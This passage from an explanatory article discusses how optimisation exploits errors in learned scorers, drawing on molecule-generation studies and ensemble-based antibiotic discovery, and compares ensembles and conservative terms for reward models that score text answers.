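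Recent work on design has moved towards other ways of using the data. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) treats the problem as ranking designs, and cites methods that generate designs with diffusion models. Best-of-n needs only a correct ranking, but gradient ascent can still find designs outside the range where the ranking holds.

For text, these comparisons suggest that the choice between an ensemble and a conservative term depends on how varied the training answers are. If the data contain many kinds of bad answer, the ensemble members' scores are more likely to differ on a new one. A conservative term may be safer when the data contain only polished answers, although it also rejects some good answers that look unfamiliar.

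### Molecules that please only one scorer

Drug designers face the same problem when they use a learned scorer to search for molecules that act on a particular protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, tested how far such scores can be trusted. They split a set of measured molecules in two and trained the scorer that guided the search on one half. They also trained two control scorers, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. As the search went on, the molecules' scores from the guiding scorer rose, but their scores from the control scorers did not rise as much.

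In *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) attributed this apparent exploitation to the scorers rather than the search. They found that the scorers disagreed about real molecules from the original data before any search. They also showed that with more suitable scorers, the generated molecules got high ratings from the control scorers too.

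A gap between two scorers' ratings doesn't by itself prove exploitation. Suppose the ratings are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.6 on ordinary molecules. Molecules that the first scorer rates 2 standard deviations above average will then average only 1.2 standard deviations above with the second, even if they were picked from a catalogue rather than optimised. Exploitation would show up as a larger gap than this. A comparison of two reward models on optimised answers needs the same baseline from ordinary answers.

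The dispute is about what causes the gap, but the search's own score is too high under both explanations. An ensemble could reduce that overstatement in either case if its members make different errors. But neither study made the molecules, so high ratings from the control scorers could still reflect an error that all the scorers share.

Laboratory tests can show whether molecules chosen by a learned scorer work. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) used an ensemble of neural networks to rank several thousand existing compounds by how likely they were to stop bacteria from growing. About half of the top-ranked compounds they tested stopped bacterial growth, including one they named halicin, which also worked in infected mice.

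The laboratory tests included no comparison group of compounds chosen by a single network, so they don't show how much the ensemble contributed. Picking from an existing library is also a mild form of best-of-n, with no generator that could learn to produce exploits. The closest equivalent in text would be using an ensemble to choose among a few thousand finished answers and having people check its top choices.
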